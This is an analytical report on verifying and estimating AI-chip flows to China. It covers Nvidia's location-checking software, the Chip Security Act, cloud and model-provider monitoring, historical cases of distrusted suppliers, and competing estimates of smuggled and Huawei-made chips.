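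NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software reports how busy each GPU is, its temperature, power use and errors, and its driver and firmware versions. It keeps this data for 365 days by default, according to the *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*. Customers can sort their machines by country or data centre, but they assign these labels themselves. A smuggler could label a machine in Shenzhen as Malaysian, so a location check has to rely on the timing.

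Nvidia later made the tool compulsory for some customers. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November Nvidia announced it would require the tool for all "neoclouds" outside the United States, meaning newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, but gave no start date. The tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia said it would also keep checking chips at customers' sites. Customers must use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, which suggests the government would see the results only during audits.

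The check is weakest for the chips that Washington has been willing to license to China, such as the H200. Fleet Intelligence can cryptographically confirm a chip's identity only on the Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin generations, according to Nvidia. The H200 is from the older Hopper generation. This may be a limit of Nvidia's service more than of the chips, since Transformer reports a successful demonstration of timed, signed replies on the H100, another Hopper chip.

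### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require exporters to secure their chips against smuggling. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year after the bill becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips, meaning a reliable way to tell whether someone has illegally diverted them. The department could choose timed replies or settle for periodic audits at the buyer's site.

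Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that inspections should be random, because a company that knows the date can move the evidence first. The alleged use of replica servers in the Super Micro case suggests the danger is real. The bill does not require a kill switch to disable chips remotely, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page in favour of the bill, quotes a clause that rules out reading it that way. The clause is relevant to Chinese suspicions that American chips contain tracking devices or backdoors.

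As introduced, the bill would also require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS. This could help the government see more than the location checks would. Toshiba and Kongsberg knew about their illegal sales to the Soviet Union and kept quiet. A reporting requirement would not make companies like these confess, but it would give innocent exporters a reason to pass on their doubts about a customer.

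The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review in which Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could meet the requirements. Foster had nothing in writing and wants the bill to pass. But less than three weeks after the interview, Nvidia announced its own requirement for neoclouds, which makes it hard to argue that the checks are infeasible, at least for its newer chips.

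In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures, including the Chip Security Act, to Congress's annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). A day later, Faisal (2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*) reported that Scott's was the last approval needed and that Congress could release the final text within days. The Chip Security Act had not become law by then.

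### Knowing where a chip is and what it computes

A company in Beijing can rent GPUs in Malaysia and train a model on them over the network. The GPUs will pass every location check because they are where their licence says they should be. Avellar and Grunewald therefore treat a chip's location, its user and its use as three separate things to verify.

Fleet Intelligence reveals a little about how GPUs are used, but it collects data only about the machines, not the programs they run. If thousands of GPUs in one building run near full power for six weeks, they may well be training a large model, but they could also be answering questions for a popular chatbot or running a scientific simulation. IBM's staff at Intourist would have learned more about use, since they could have checked the programs as well.

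### Cloud computing

A cloud company knows much more than a chip seller because it runs the computers and bills for their use. It knows which account rented how many chips, for how long, and how the account paid. It can also watch traffic patterns. Training a large model keeps many chips exchanging data with one another for weeks, whereas a chatbot handles many short requests from outside and is usually busier when its users are awake.

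The bill alone can show roughly how large a model a customer is training. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in a large training run it might average 40 per cent of that. If a customer rents 2,000 of them for 60 days, or about 5.2 million seconds, the total is

2,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 5.2 million ≈ 4 × 10²⁴ operations

which is close to what the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train its V3 model in 2024. The host can calculate this without looking at the customer's data. It would not learn what the model was for or how good it was.

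To find out what a customer is running, the host would have to inspect the customer's files or the machines' memory. It often has the technical means, but contracts, privacy law and the fear of losing other customers discourage it. Customers can also use encryption that protects data even while the chips process it. Tang and Tran found that their expert working group was more cautious about monitoring workloads than about checking locations, partly because monitoring would also put researchers and ordinary companies under surveillance.

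A Chinese customer can also hide who it is or how much computing power it uses. Chinese-linked users have rented computing power through intermediaries in countries with permissive rules, so the host may know only the intermediary. A customer can split a large job among several accounts or companies. If it can divide the work among ten clusters, a rule meant to catch the whole job has to apply to clusters a tenth of the size, which brings in many more innocent users. The host would also have to compare accounts to see that they belong together.

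American cloud companies have no general duty to report their Chinese customers, largely because export controls were developed to govern goods that cross borders, and a chip in Virginia does not leave the country when someone in Shanghai rents it. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training certain large AI models, but it did not put the rule into force. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to bring cloud services clearly under export-control law, and in late November Nvidia was still urging Congress to give the government that authority.

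The government can get some information without such a law. The H200 licences require sellers to disclose remote users. In November 2026, BIS issued remote-access rules that limit chip rentals by Chinese firms. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that these rules also require a licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Applications for those licences should tell BIS more about data centres there. American agencies can also demand a cloud company's records, as they did under PRISM, but they have to know which accounts to ask about. Nobody outside the government knows how often they use this power to follow Chinese AI development.

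### AI models

A company that hosts an AI model receives the questions, code and documents that users submit. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, do not offer their models in China. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also barred companies whose majority owners are in China, wherever those companies operate. Chinese users still reach the models through resellers and software that disguises their location. Both developers monitor their services for misuse and publish reports on some of what they find.

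Some of these users have revealed projects that do not depend on American models. In February 2025 OpenAI reported banning accounts, probably run from China, whose users had sought help with sales pitches and code for a surveillance tool. The users said the tool monitored social media for protests in the West and sent reports to Chinese security services. It appeared to run on another company's model, so OpenAI learned of it only because its makers asked ChatGPT for help. A year later OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had used ChatGPT to keep a record of covert operations against critics abroad. ChatGPT had refused to plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, Takaichi Sanae, but the user later asked it to edit a report on a campaign that had apparently gone ahead without its help.

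In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. It had high confidence that the hackers were working for the Chinese state. Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Because the hackers gave their instructions through Anthropic's service, the company had records that let it reconstruct the operation over about ten days, ban the accounts and warn the victims. If the hackers had run a downloaded model on their own computers, no AI company would have had those records.

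The developers also say they have caught Chinese competitors copying their models through distillation, or training one model on the answers of another. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million of them to MiniMax. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek the same month in a memo to a congressional committee.

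Distillation requests can reveal what a competitor is working on, much as the VPK's list showed which products Soviet designers lacked. Anthropic says Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on coding and the use of software tools. DeepSeek sought step-by-step reasoning, as well as harmless-sounding answers to politically sensitive questions, presumably to train its own models to avoid censored topics. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours. A chip supplier or cloud company would have been unlikely to notice any of this.

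Anthropic competes with these companies and favours tighter export controls, so it has an interest in making the copying look serious, and outsiders cannot check its attributions without the underlying records. The reports also cover only the users the developers caught. Anthropic described one network of resellers that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. American agencies can read the published reports, receive more from the companies privately or demand records under the law that allowed PRISM. They would learn little in any of these ways about a Chinese laboratory that uses only its own models.

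## What do buyers do when they stop trusting a supplier?

A country may stop buying from a supplier that is still willing to sell because it suspects tampering or expects a cutoff. Many of Crypto AG's customers were suspicious but kept buying. Iran and China reacted more strongly to later discoveries, but both also had other reasons to want their own products, so it is hard to say how much distrust drove their reactions.

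### Iran's sabotaged imports

Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin so fast that an unsteady power supply can destroy them. In 2006 about 50 centrifuges exploded at Natanz, its main enrichment site. Gholamreza Aghazadeh, who headed Iran's atomic energy organisation, said the following year that someone had manipulated the power supplies, which had come from Turkey. He said his staff now checked all imported equipment before using it.

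Iran kept importing equipment for its nuclear programme. In March 2014 its Atomic Energy Organisation announced that it had foiled several acts of industrial sabotage, one of them at the unfinished reactor at Arak. In January 2025 Mohammad Javad Zarif, then a vice-president, said that the organisation had bought a platform for centrifuges and found explosives hidden inside. These accounts come from Iranian officials, who could blame sabotage for ordinary equipment failures. But if the accounts are roughly right, Iran was still buying centrifuge equipment from suppliers it could not trust long after the explosions at Natanz.

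Iran learned to make its own centrifuges because no government would openly sell them, and distrust of suppliers probably had little to do with the decision. It got its first drawings and sample parts in 1987 from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and spent about two decades learning to make the machines. It went on importing materials and equipment that are hard to make well, such as high-strength steel, carbon fibre, vacuum pumps and pressure gauges. American prosecutors found that Sihai Cheng, a Chinese citizen, had helped send Iran more than 1,000 pressure gauges from a Massachusetts company between 2009 and 2012. Iran bought such parts through middlemen, so it had little chance of getting a guarantee from the manufacturer.

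Domestic parts offered Iran limited protection. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, probably ruined about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in 2009 and 2010. It infected industrial controllers made by the German company Siemens and changed the centrifuges' speed, but only where the frequency converters (devices that set a motor's speed) came from either a Finnish company or Fararo Paya, a company in Tehran. Israel and the United States bombed Natanz and Iran's other enrichment sites in June 2025, and it is unclear how many centrifuges Iran could now build without imports.

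### Intercepted routers and Document 79

China had more choice than Iran, because American companies were eager to sell it computers and software. In June 2013 newspapers began to publish NSA documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had leaked. One of them, a 2010 newsletter that the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in *No Place to Hide* (2014), described how the agency tampered with network equipment bound for foreign customers. Staff intercepted a shipment, took it to a secret location, installed an implant that would later contact the NSA, then repacked the equipment and sent it on. A photograph showed them opening a box from Cisco, the largest American maker of network equipment. One implant had contacted the NSA from inside Syria's state telecommunications company.

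Nothing in the newsletter suggests that Cisco knew about the interceptions. Its chief executive, John Chambers, complained to President Obama, and the company later offered to ship equipment to decoy addresses so that an interceptor could not tell who had ordered it. Crypto AG had taken part in deceiving its customers, but with interception even an honest maker could not guarantee what arrived. A customer who took apart one router and found it clean learned nothing about the next shipment.

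Chinese buyers soon cut back. Cisco's orders from China fell 18 per cent in the quarter to October 2013, compared with a year earlier. Reuters reported in 2015 that the central government's approved purchasing list had included 60 Cisco products in 2012 and none by late 2014. The government had removed a third of all foreign technology brands from the list, but more than half of those selling security products. Fear of spying would produce this pattern, whereas a simple preference for Chinese goods should have affected all kinds of product about equally.

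Replacing what was already installed took much longer. In 2014 China's banking regulator wanted "secure and controllable" technology to make up 75 per cent of banks' systems by 2019, but it suspended the detailed rules after foreign companies and governments protested. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Beijing had told government offices to remove foreign computers and software within three years. Document 79, issued in September 2022, requires state-owned companies in finance, energy and other sectors to replace the foreign software in their IT systems by 2027 and to report their progress every quarter, according to the Wall Street Journal, which revealed the order in 2024. Officials considered it so sensitive that they showed it to executives but didn't let them make copies.

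Even if every company meets the deadline, the change will have taken 14 years from Snowden's first disclosures. Some of the replacements are also partly foreign. The Chinese operating system Kylin is built on Linux, which programmers around the world develop, and several Chinese processors use designs licensed from abroad. But anyone can inspect and copy Linux, and no company can stop delivering it, so it gives the United States much less supplier access than Windows did.

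Chinese buyers had reasons besides Snowden's disclosures to move away from American suppliers. Alibaba, the e-commerce company, had been replacing IBM computers and Oracle databases for years, largely to save money, and its payments business switched off its last big IBM machine in May 2013, a month before the first disclosures. American politicians had also been trying to keep the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE out of American networks, so Beijing may have been retaliating. The disclosures gave officials who already favoured Chinese suppliers a much stronger argument.

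### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened AI chip, to comply with American export limits. Washington blocked its export anyway in April 2025, then reversed the decision in July. On 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned the company to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip. An Nvidia spokesperson told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely (Fortune, 2025).

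The regulator's notice, in the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, asserted that Nvidia's chips had serious security issues but described no flaw in the H20. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and a disclosure by unnamed American experts that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, connected the summons to the Chip Security Act, which Senator Cotton had introduced that May. The bill did not show that the H20 contained tracking functions, but it gave buyers reason to take the possibility seriously, since lawmakers in the seller's own country were proposing to make such functions compulsory.

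Over the following weeks, Chinese authorities urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg. The Financial Times reported that officials had also taken offence at Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, who had said on television that the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. H20 sales came to only about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025 because of geopolitics and growing Chinese competition, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call. In November, Reuters reported that Beijing had barred foreign AI chips from new state-funded data centres, and that projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any they had installed.

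Washington then began to license the much more powerful H200 in January 2026. On 22 April Lutnick told a Senate hearing that Nvidia had not sold any to China. The Standard's *Nvidia has not yet sold its H200 AI chips to China* quotes his explanation that Beijing had not let companies buy them "because they're trying to keep their investment focused on their own domestic industry".

That was probably only part of the reason. In February, BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia had not accepted the proposed American conditions, including a know-your-customer requirement. The Standard also mentions disagreements in both countries over the terms. A letter in Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senator Coons investigates Commerce Secretary Lutnick's statements on Nvidia H200 chip exports* (2026) noted that Jensen Huang, then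 Nvidia's chief executive, had said in March that both governments had given the necessary approvals. Lutnick had an interest in blaming Beijing, and Huang had an interest in reassuring investors.

The American terms may also have made the chips less attractive. They required each chip to pass through an American testing laboratory, and buyers who remembered the NSA's newsletter might have seen a risk in leaving the chips in American hands, even temporarily.

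China began to let in some H200 chips over the summer. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that "very few" had shipped by July (The Standard, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*). The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that Chinese companies could now apply to buy the chips if they specified how many they wanted and why, and that the total might be kept below 200,000. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) adds that most of each company's American allowance, understood to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. Washington had approved about ten companies, so Beijing's ceiling was perhaps a fifth of what the Americans would have allowed.

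Beijing wanted companies to train models on H200s and to prefer Chinese chips for inference, the everyday work of running those models. This suggests that the rule was mainly meant to reserve the larger and easier part of the market for Chinese chipmakers. Officials who believed that the H200 contained a backdoor would hardly have offered it to DeepSeek and other leading developers for their most valuable work. Security may still have played some part, because a company can cut a training cluster off from the internet, whereas chips used to answer the public's questions have to be connected and handle users' data.

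By November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, and small quantities had entered China through intermediaries and indirect routes. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. Without giving a reason, she said Nvidia had since stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

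These figures are hard to reconcile. At an assumed $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would pay for about 80,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Either Nvidia has not counted most of the Hong Kong chips as sales to China, or the anonymous estimate is too high. In any case, China was a minor customer, since the licensed sales made up about 2 per cent of the $115.8 billion in total revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter.

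China has not finished replacing Nvidia. Nvidia's H200 chip can still do things that Chinese chips cannot, and by the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. Chinese chips still depend on foreign technology, including imported chipmaking machines and, in Huawei's case, chips it allegedly got from TSMC.

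### Did American controls drive China to its own chips?

Huang has said that American restrictions cut Nvidia's share of China's market for AI data-centre chips from a near monopoly to effectively nothing. The Trump administration has similarly defended the H200 sales by saying they discourage Huawei and others from redoubling their efforts to catch up. The opposing view is that Beijing decided on self-reliance long ago and would have pursued it whatever Washington did. Feng (2026) reports in *Game-changer?* that analysts likewise saw the July opening as temporary relief for companies short of training chips, with the long-term aim unchanged.

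The dates of the policies support the second view. A 2006 national plan aimed to cut China's dependence on foreign technology to 30 per cent or less by 2020. China set up a national chip fund of about 139 billion yuan in 2014, and a year later its "Made in China 2025" programme set a target of 70 per cent domestic supply for core components and materials. The first serious US action against a Chinese technology company, a short-lived ban on sales to ZTE, came in 2016, and the United States did not restrict AI chips until October 2022.

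But Chinese AI companies kept buying from Nvidia throughout those years because its chips were faster and its software was better. The controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers they had not been able to win on merit. State funding also grew, with the chip fund raising about 204 billion yuan in 2019, the year Washington cut off Huawei, and 344 billion in 2024. However, Beijing would probably have spent more on AI chips even without the American restrictions, because ChatGPT came out less than two months after the 2022 controls and made those chips far more important everywhere.

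Purchases before and after each change provide a better test:

| Period | Washington | Beijing | What Chinese companies bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to April 2025 | Allowed the H20 until early April | No known ban | $4.6 billion of H20s |
| August to October 2025 | Allowed the H20 again | Discouraged purchases | About $50 million of H20s |
| January to early July 2026 | Licensed the H200 | Withheld most approvals | Almost no H200s |
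| August to October 2026 | Licensed the H200 | Approved small quantities | $2.4 billion of Hopper chips |

After Washington moved in July 2025 to allow Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China again, Beijing's decisions came to limit sales more than Washington's did. H20 sales fell by about 99 per cent from their level that spring. Some of the fall was due to the time Nvidia needed to get licences and restart supply, but the company itself said that large orders had not materialised.

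Those who blame the export controls can reasonably reply that the controls may have caused Beijing's refusal. Nvidia made the H20 only to comply with American rules, and Washington blocked it anyway. After that, Chinese officials had to assume that Washington could withdraw any permission. Reopening sales would not restore their trust, so they would refuse the chips under either explanation.

Beijing will pursue self-reliance even in products that the United States never refused to sell. Document 79 orders Chinese banks and oil companies to replace ordinary office software, which Washington let them buy. By 2022, though, Beijing had also seen what happened to Huawei. Document 79 gave state companies about five years to make the change, whereas the 2025 order made some data-centre projects remove chips they had already installed. The controls probably account for part of the greater urgency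 in 2025, and the growing importance of AI for much of the rest.

The evidence that American tracking plans caused the change is weaker. In March 2024, 14 months before Senator Cotton introduced his bill, Shanghai set a target for more than half the chips in its AI computing centres to be Chinese by 2025. The bill gave the regulator something to cite against the H20, but the preference for Chinese chips was already official policy. If Congress makes location checks compulsory, Beijing will have a better argument for refusing American chips and may find it easier to persuade private companies.

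Those companies do not seem to share the government's distrust. By October 2026 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). The card is a weaker product that American rules allow. Total Chinese orders exceeded 6 million, although Nvidia expected to make at most 3 million worldwide in 2027. Buyers who expect to receive 5 or 10 per cent of their order have a reason to order too much, so real demand is probably smaller. Even so, companies that wanted to be rid of Nvidia would not be ordering its cards. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the Chinese regulator had told companies to stop buying a similar card, the RTX Pro 6000D. If Beijing blocks the new card too, it will be refusing a product that Washington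 allows and that China's largest technology companies want.

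## How well can a rival's AI chips be counted without sales records?

If Beijing keeps refusing Nvidia's chips, American sales records will cover less and less of China's AI industry. They already miss most of it, because smugglers keep their sales secret and Huawei does not publish how many AI chips it makes. Several research groups estimate these numbers, usually with a range, and the width of the range shows roughly how well outsiders can count the chips.

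### Four ways to get chips

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in 2026 by a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, counts four sources of computing capacity separately. It measures them in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the peak output of one Nvidia H100 chip in 8-bit arithmetic. For each source it gives a 90% interval, the range within which the estimator is 90 per cent confident that the true figure lies. The sources differ in size, so the easiest way to compare the intervals is to divide the top of each one by the bottom:

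| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 1.4 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 2.0 |
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 3.0 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 7.0 |

The estimate for legal imports has the narrowest interval because the sellers are public companies. ChinaTalk takes most of its import figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales estimates Nvidia's sales by dividing the company's revenue by estimated prices. This seems to work well. Jensen Huang said that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China, and this method gave 4.3 million and 2.5 million.

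Chips are also easier to count if they were sold in only one market, as the H20 was. ChinaTalk could assign all of the roughly 1.5 million H20s to Chinese buyers. Nvidia sold the A100 all over the world, including to China until October 2022, and most of the uncertainty about legal imports comes from guessing China's share of those sales.

Chinese-made chips have the next narrowest interval, partly because some Chinese chipmakers publish accounts too. Cambricon, whose shares trade in Shanghai, disclosed that it sold 117,436 chips in 2025. Epoch AI estimates from the company's revenue that about 7,200 of these were small, cheap chips for use outside data centres, which leaves about 110,000 AI chips. The accounts also show that one customer provided 79 per cent of Cambricon's revenue in 2024, which fits separate reports that ByteDance bought about 20,000 of the 25,000 AI chips Cambricon sold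 that year. Public documents contain more information about who buys Cambricon's chips than about who ends up with the chips Nvidia bills to Singapore.

Huawei makes more than three-quarters of Chinese AI chips but publishes no figures from which they can be counted. Only some smaller firms do, although ChinaTalk writes that the domestic numbers can be derived directly from company reports. For Huawei, ChinaTalk uses Epoch AI's figures, which combine outside analysts' estimates.

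The chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are harder to count because cloud companies don't disclose the figures. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud providers what share of their capacity serves firms headquartered in China, and none would say. It added up the clusters it could find, such as one that Oracle operates for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, and multiplied the total to allow for those it had missed. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) relays a similar figure from the South China Morning Post, about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If the newspaper's figure draws on the same few known clusters, its agreement with ChinaTalk's estimate is weak confirmation. A legal duty to report Chinese customers would quickly narrow the range of estimates, because the cloud companies already have the records.

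The estimate for smuggled chips has by far the widest uncertainty interval. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 by 30 per cent, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100 equivalents, because of a single case in which prosecutors charged men affiliated with Super Micro.

Outsiders are best at counting the American chips that China buys legally, followed by Chinese-made chips, and worst at counting the American chips that China smuggles or rents. Their accuracy depends on whether somebody keeps a record and publishes it or has to hand it over. This complicates the argument that a supplier loses information when it refuses to sell. A Chinese company's chips remain fairly easy to count if it replaces its H20s with Cambricon chips, but largely disappear from the figures if it turns to smuggled Blackwells.

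### What the intervals leave out

The intervals measure how well outsiders can count from public sources. American officials also have export licences, intercepted messages and their own satellites, and may know much more. ChinaTalk hopes the government has a better, secret estimate.

Much of the uncertainty about Chinese chips is about their performance, which even a complete sales record would not settle. Huawei has not published the 8-bit performance of the Ascend 910C, its best chip in 2025, so Epoch AI assumes it is about twice the 16-bit figure. Real performance may be well below the peak because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips.

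Counting in H100 equivalents (H100e) can also understate a chip's usefulness. An H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e, yet ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for running finished models because it has so much fast memory. The count also includes chips that have burnt out.

The width of an interval also depends on how it is calculated. ChinaTalk's smuggling interval adds the low ends for 2024 and 2025 (17,500 + 176,000) and the high ends (780,000 + 565,000). The true total would reach either end only if both years' figures were at the same extreme. If the errors in the two years are independent, the combined interval runs from roughly 250,000 to 1.1 million, and the ratio of top to bottom falls from 7 to between 4 and 5. Smuggling would still be the hardest of the four to count, though by a smaller margin.

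### Estimating what smugglers hide

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling in two ways. The first starts with chips that have gone missing from legal supply chains. Indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 describe missing chips amounting to about 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), nearly 90 per cent of them in two cases. The Super Micro case accounts for about 141,000 H100e. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. The shortfall there is known only because Nvidia took its own inventory, which found the equivalent of only about 86,000 chips at the company's sites. The missing 50,000 amount to about 111,000 H100e, although Epoch AI allows that none of them may have been smuggled.

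The estimate must then allow for undetected smuggling. There is almost no direct evidence of how much investigators miss, so Epoch AI looked at detection rates for other offences, such as tax evasion (about 25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It settled on a range of 10 to 80 per cent. If all 282,000 H100e really reached China, the total would be about 350,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and 2.8 million at 10 per cent. The full model also discounts the allegations, since courts have not yet tested most of them.

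The second method estimates the number of smuggled chips from the sales of Chinese dealers, who can legally sell them in China. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 of these dealers and spoke to 25. Epoch AI multiplied its estimate of the number of dealers that year (38 to 150) by its estimate of each one's annual sales (about 200 to 12,000 chips), then added an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers.

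The first method gives about 530,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The second gives 700,000, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. In each interval, the upper bound is nine or ten times the lower bound. Epoch AI combined the two into an estimate of 660,000, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million, which reduces that ratio to 5.5. The narrower interval is justified only if the two methods' errors are independent, but both methods use some of the same cases.

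This is almost 50 per cent more than ChinaTalk's 452,000. Most of the gap comes from 2025. Epoch AI counts 30 per cent more chips for that year but 54 per cent more computing capacity, because it assumes that about half the chips were Blackwells, which count for about 2.5 H100e each. Each group's central estimate lies well inside the other's interval. Both built on an earlier study of 2024 by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and both used the Super Micro indictment, so they could easily share the same errors.

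Policymakers use these numbers. Feith (2026) gave Epoch AI's range in *AI and the American Dream*, his June testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, and said the central figure was about a third of China's total computing power. He used that figure to argue for stricter enforcement. The lower end of the range would also support his argument, since hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips would still be a serious problem.

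### How many chips does Huawei make?

Analysts have estimated the number of Huawei's AI chips largely by counting the foreign parts that go into them. An Ascend 910C contains two logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, and that China had acquired 13 million stacks of foreign memory. At eight stacks each, the memory was enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

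Samsung had supplied most of the memory, including 7 million stacks in the month between Washington's announcement of new controls in December 2024 and the compliance deadline. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip components, about 38 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory in the last quarter of 2024 went to buyers outside the categories it names, which fits the reports of Chinese stockpiling.

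Because analysts could count foreign parts, their estimates of past production were fairly close. For 2025, Bernstein estimated 700,000 Ascend chips and Patel and colleagues estimated 805,000. The US Commerce Department gave a much lower figure of 200,000, but Epoch AI suggests that it may have meant only chips made entirely in China. If it meant all Ascend chips, its estimate was further from the consensus than those of analysts working from trade data, even though the department has access to secret intelligence.

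Forecasts for 2026 differed much more. Patel and colleagues expected the foreign memory to run out and CXMT, China's main memory maker, to produce only enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. That same autumn, people familiar with Huawei's plans told Bloomberg, in a story carried by The Japan Times, that it would make about 600,000. They also gave a figure of up to 1.6 million dies across the whole Ascend line, which Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* compares with up to 1 million in 2025. Mistaking dies for chips would considerably overstate Huawei's output. Feith cited a range from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell model. The highest estimate, 1.5 million chips, came a year later in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a summary of a longer report by Epoch AI.

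The forecasts use different units, but each converts roughly into H100e, at 0.76 for a 910C and 2.5 for a B300:

| Forecast for 2026 | As published | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 250,000–300,000 910Cs | 190,000–230,000 |
| Institute for Progress, October 2025 | 62,000–160,000 B300-equivalents | 155,000–400,000 |
| Bloomberg's sources, autumn 2025 | 600,000 910Cs, plus other models | More than 456,000 |
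| Somala and Bye, September 2026 | 1.5 million chips of three models | 880,000 |

The highest figure is nearly six times the lowest. Part of the spread is due to timing, since Somala and Bye were writing after most of the year had passed. Their figure also matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, although neither figure is an actual count.

The biggest reason for the difference is that Huawei designed a new chip, the Ascend 950PR, to work without high-bandwidth memory. The longer report estimates 750,000 of these. It also estimates that Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory would support about 240,000 other chips, close to what Patel and colleagues had forecast. Another 430,000 would use leftover or previously smuggled foreign memory, and 80,000 would use newly smuggled memory. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory but dismissed it as unsuitable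 for leading AI models. Huawei used it in a chip meant for the stage of a model's work that least needs fast memory. A foreign memory maker might have learned of the change if Huawei had ordered from it, but Huawei probably bought the slower memory from CXMT, a Chinese company.

### Counting from above: Huawei's Horinger site

Without sales records, researchers can study the buildings where the chips run. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends satellite images as an independent check because company publications are not enough. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used such images in November 2026 to estimate the capacity of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI sites in China.

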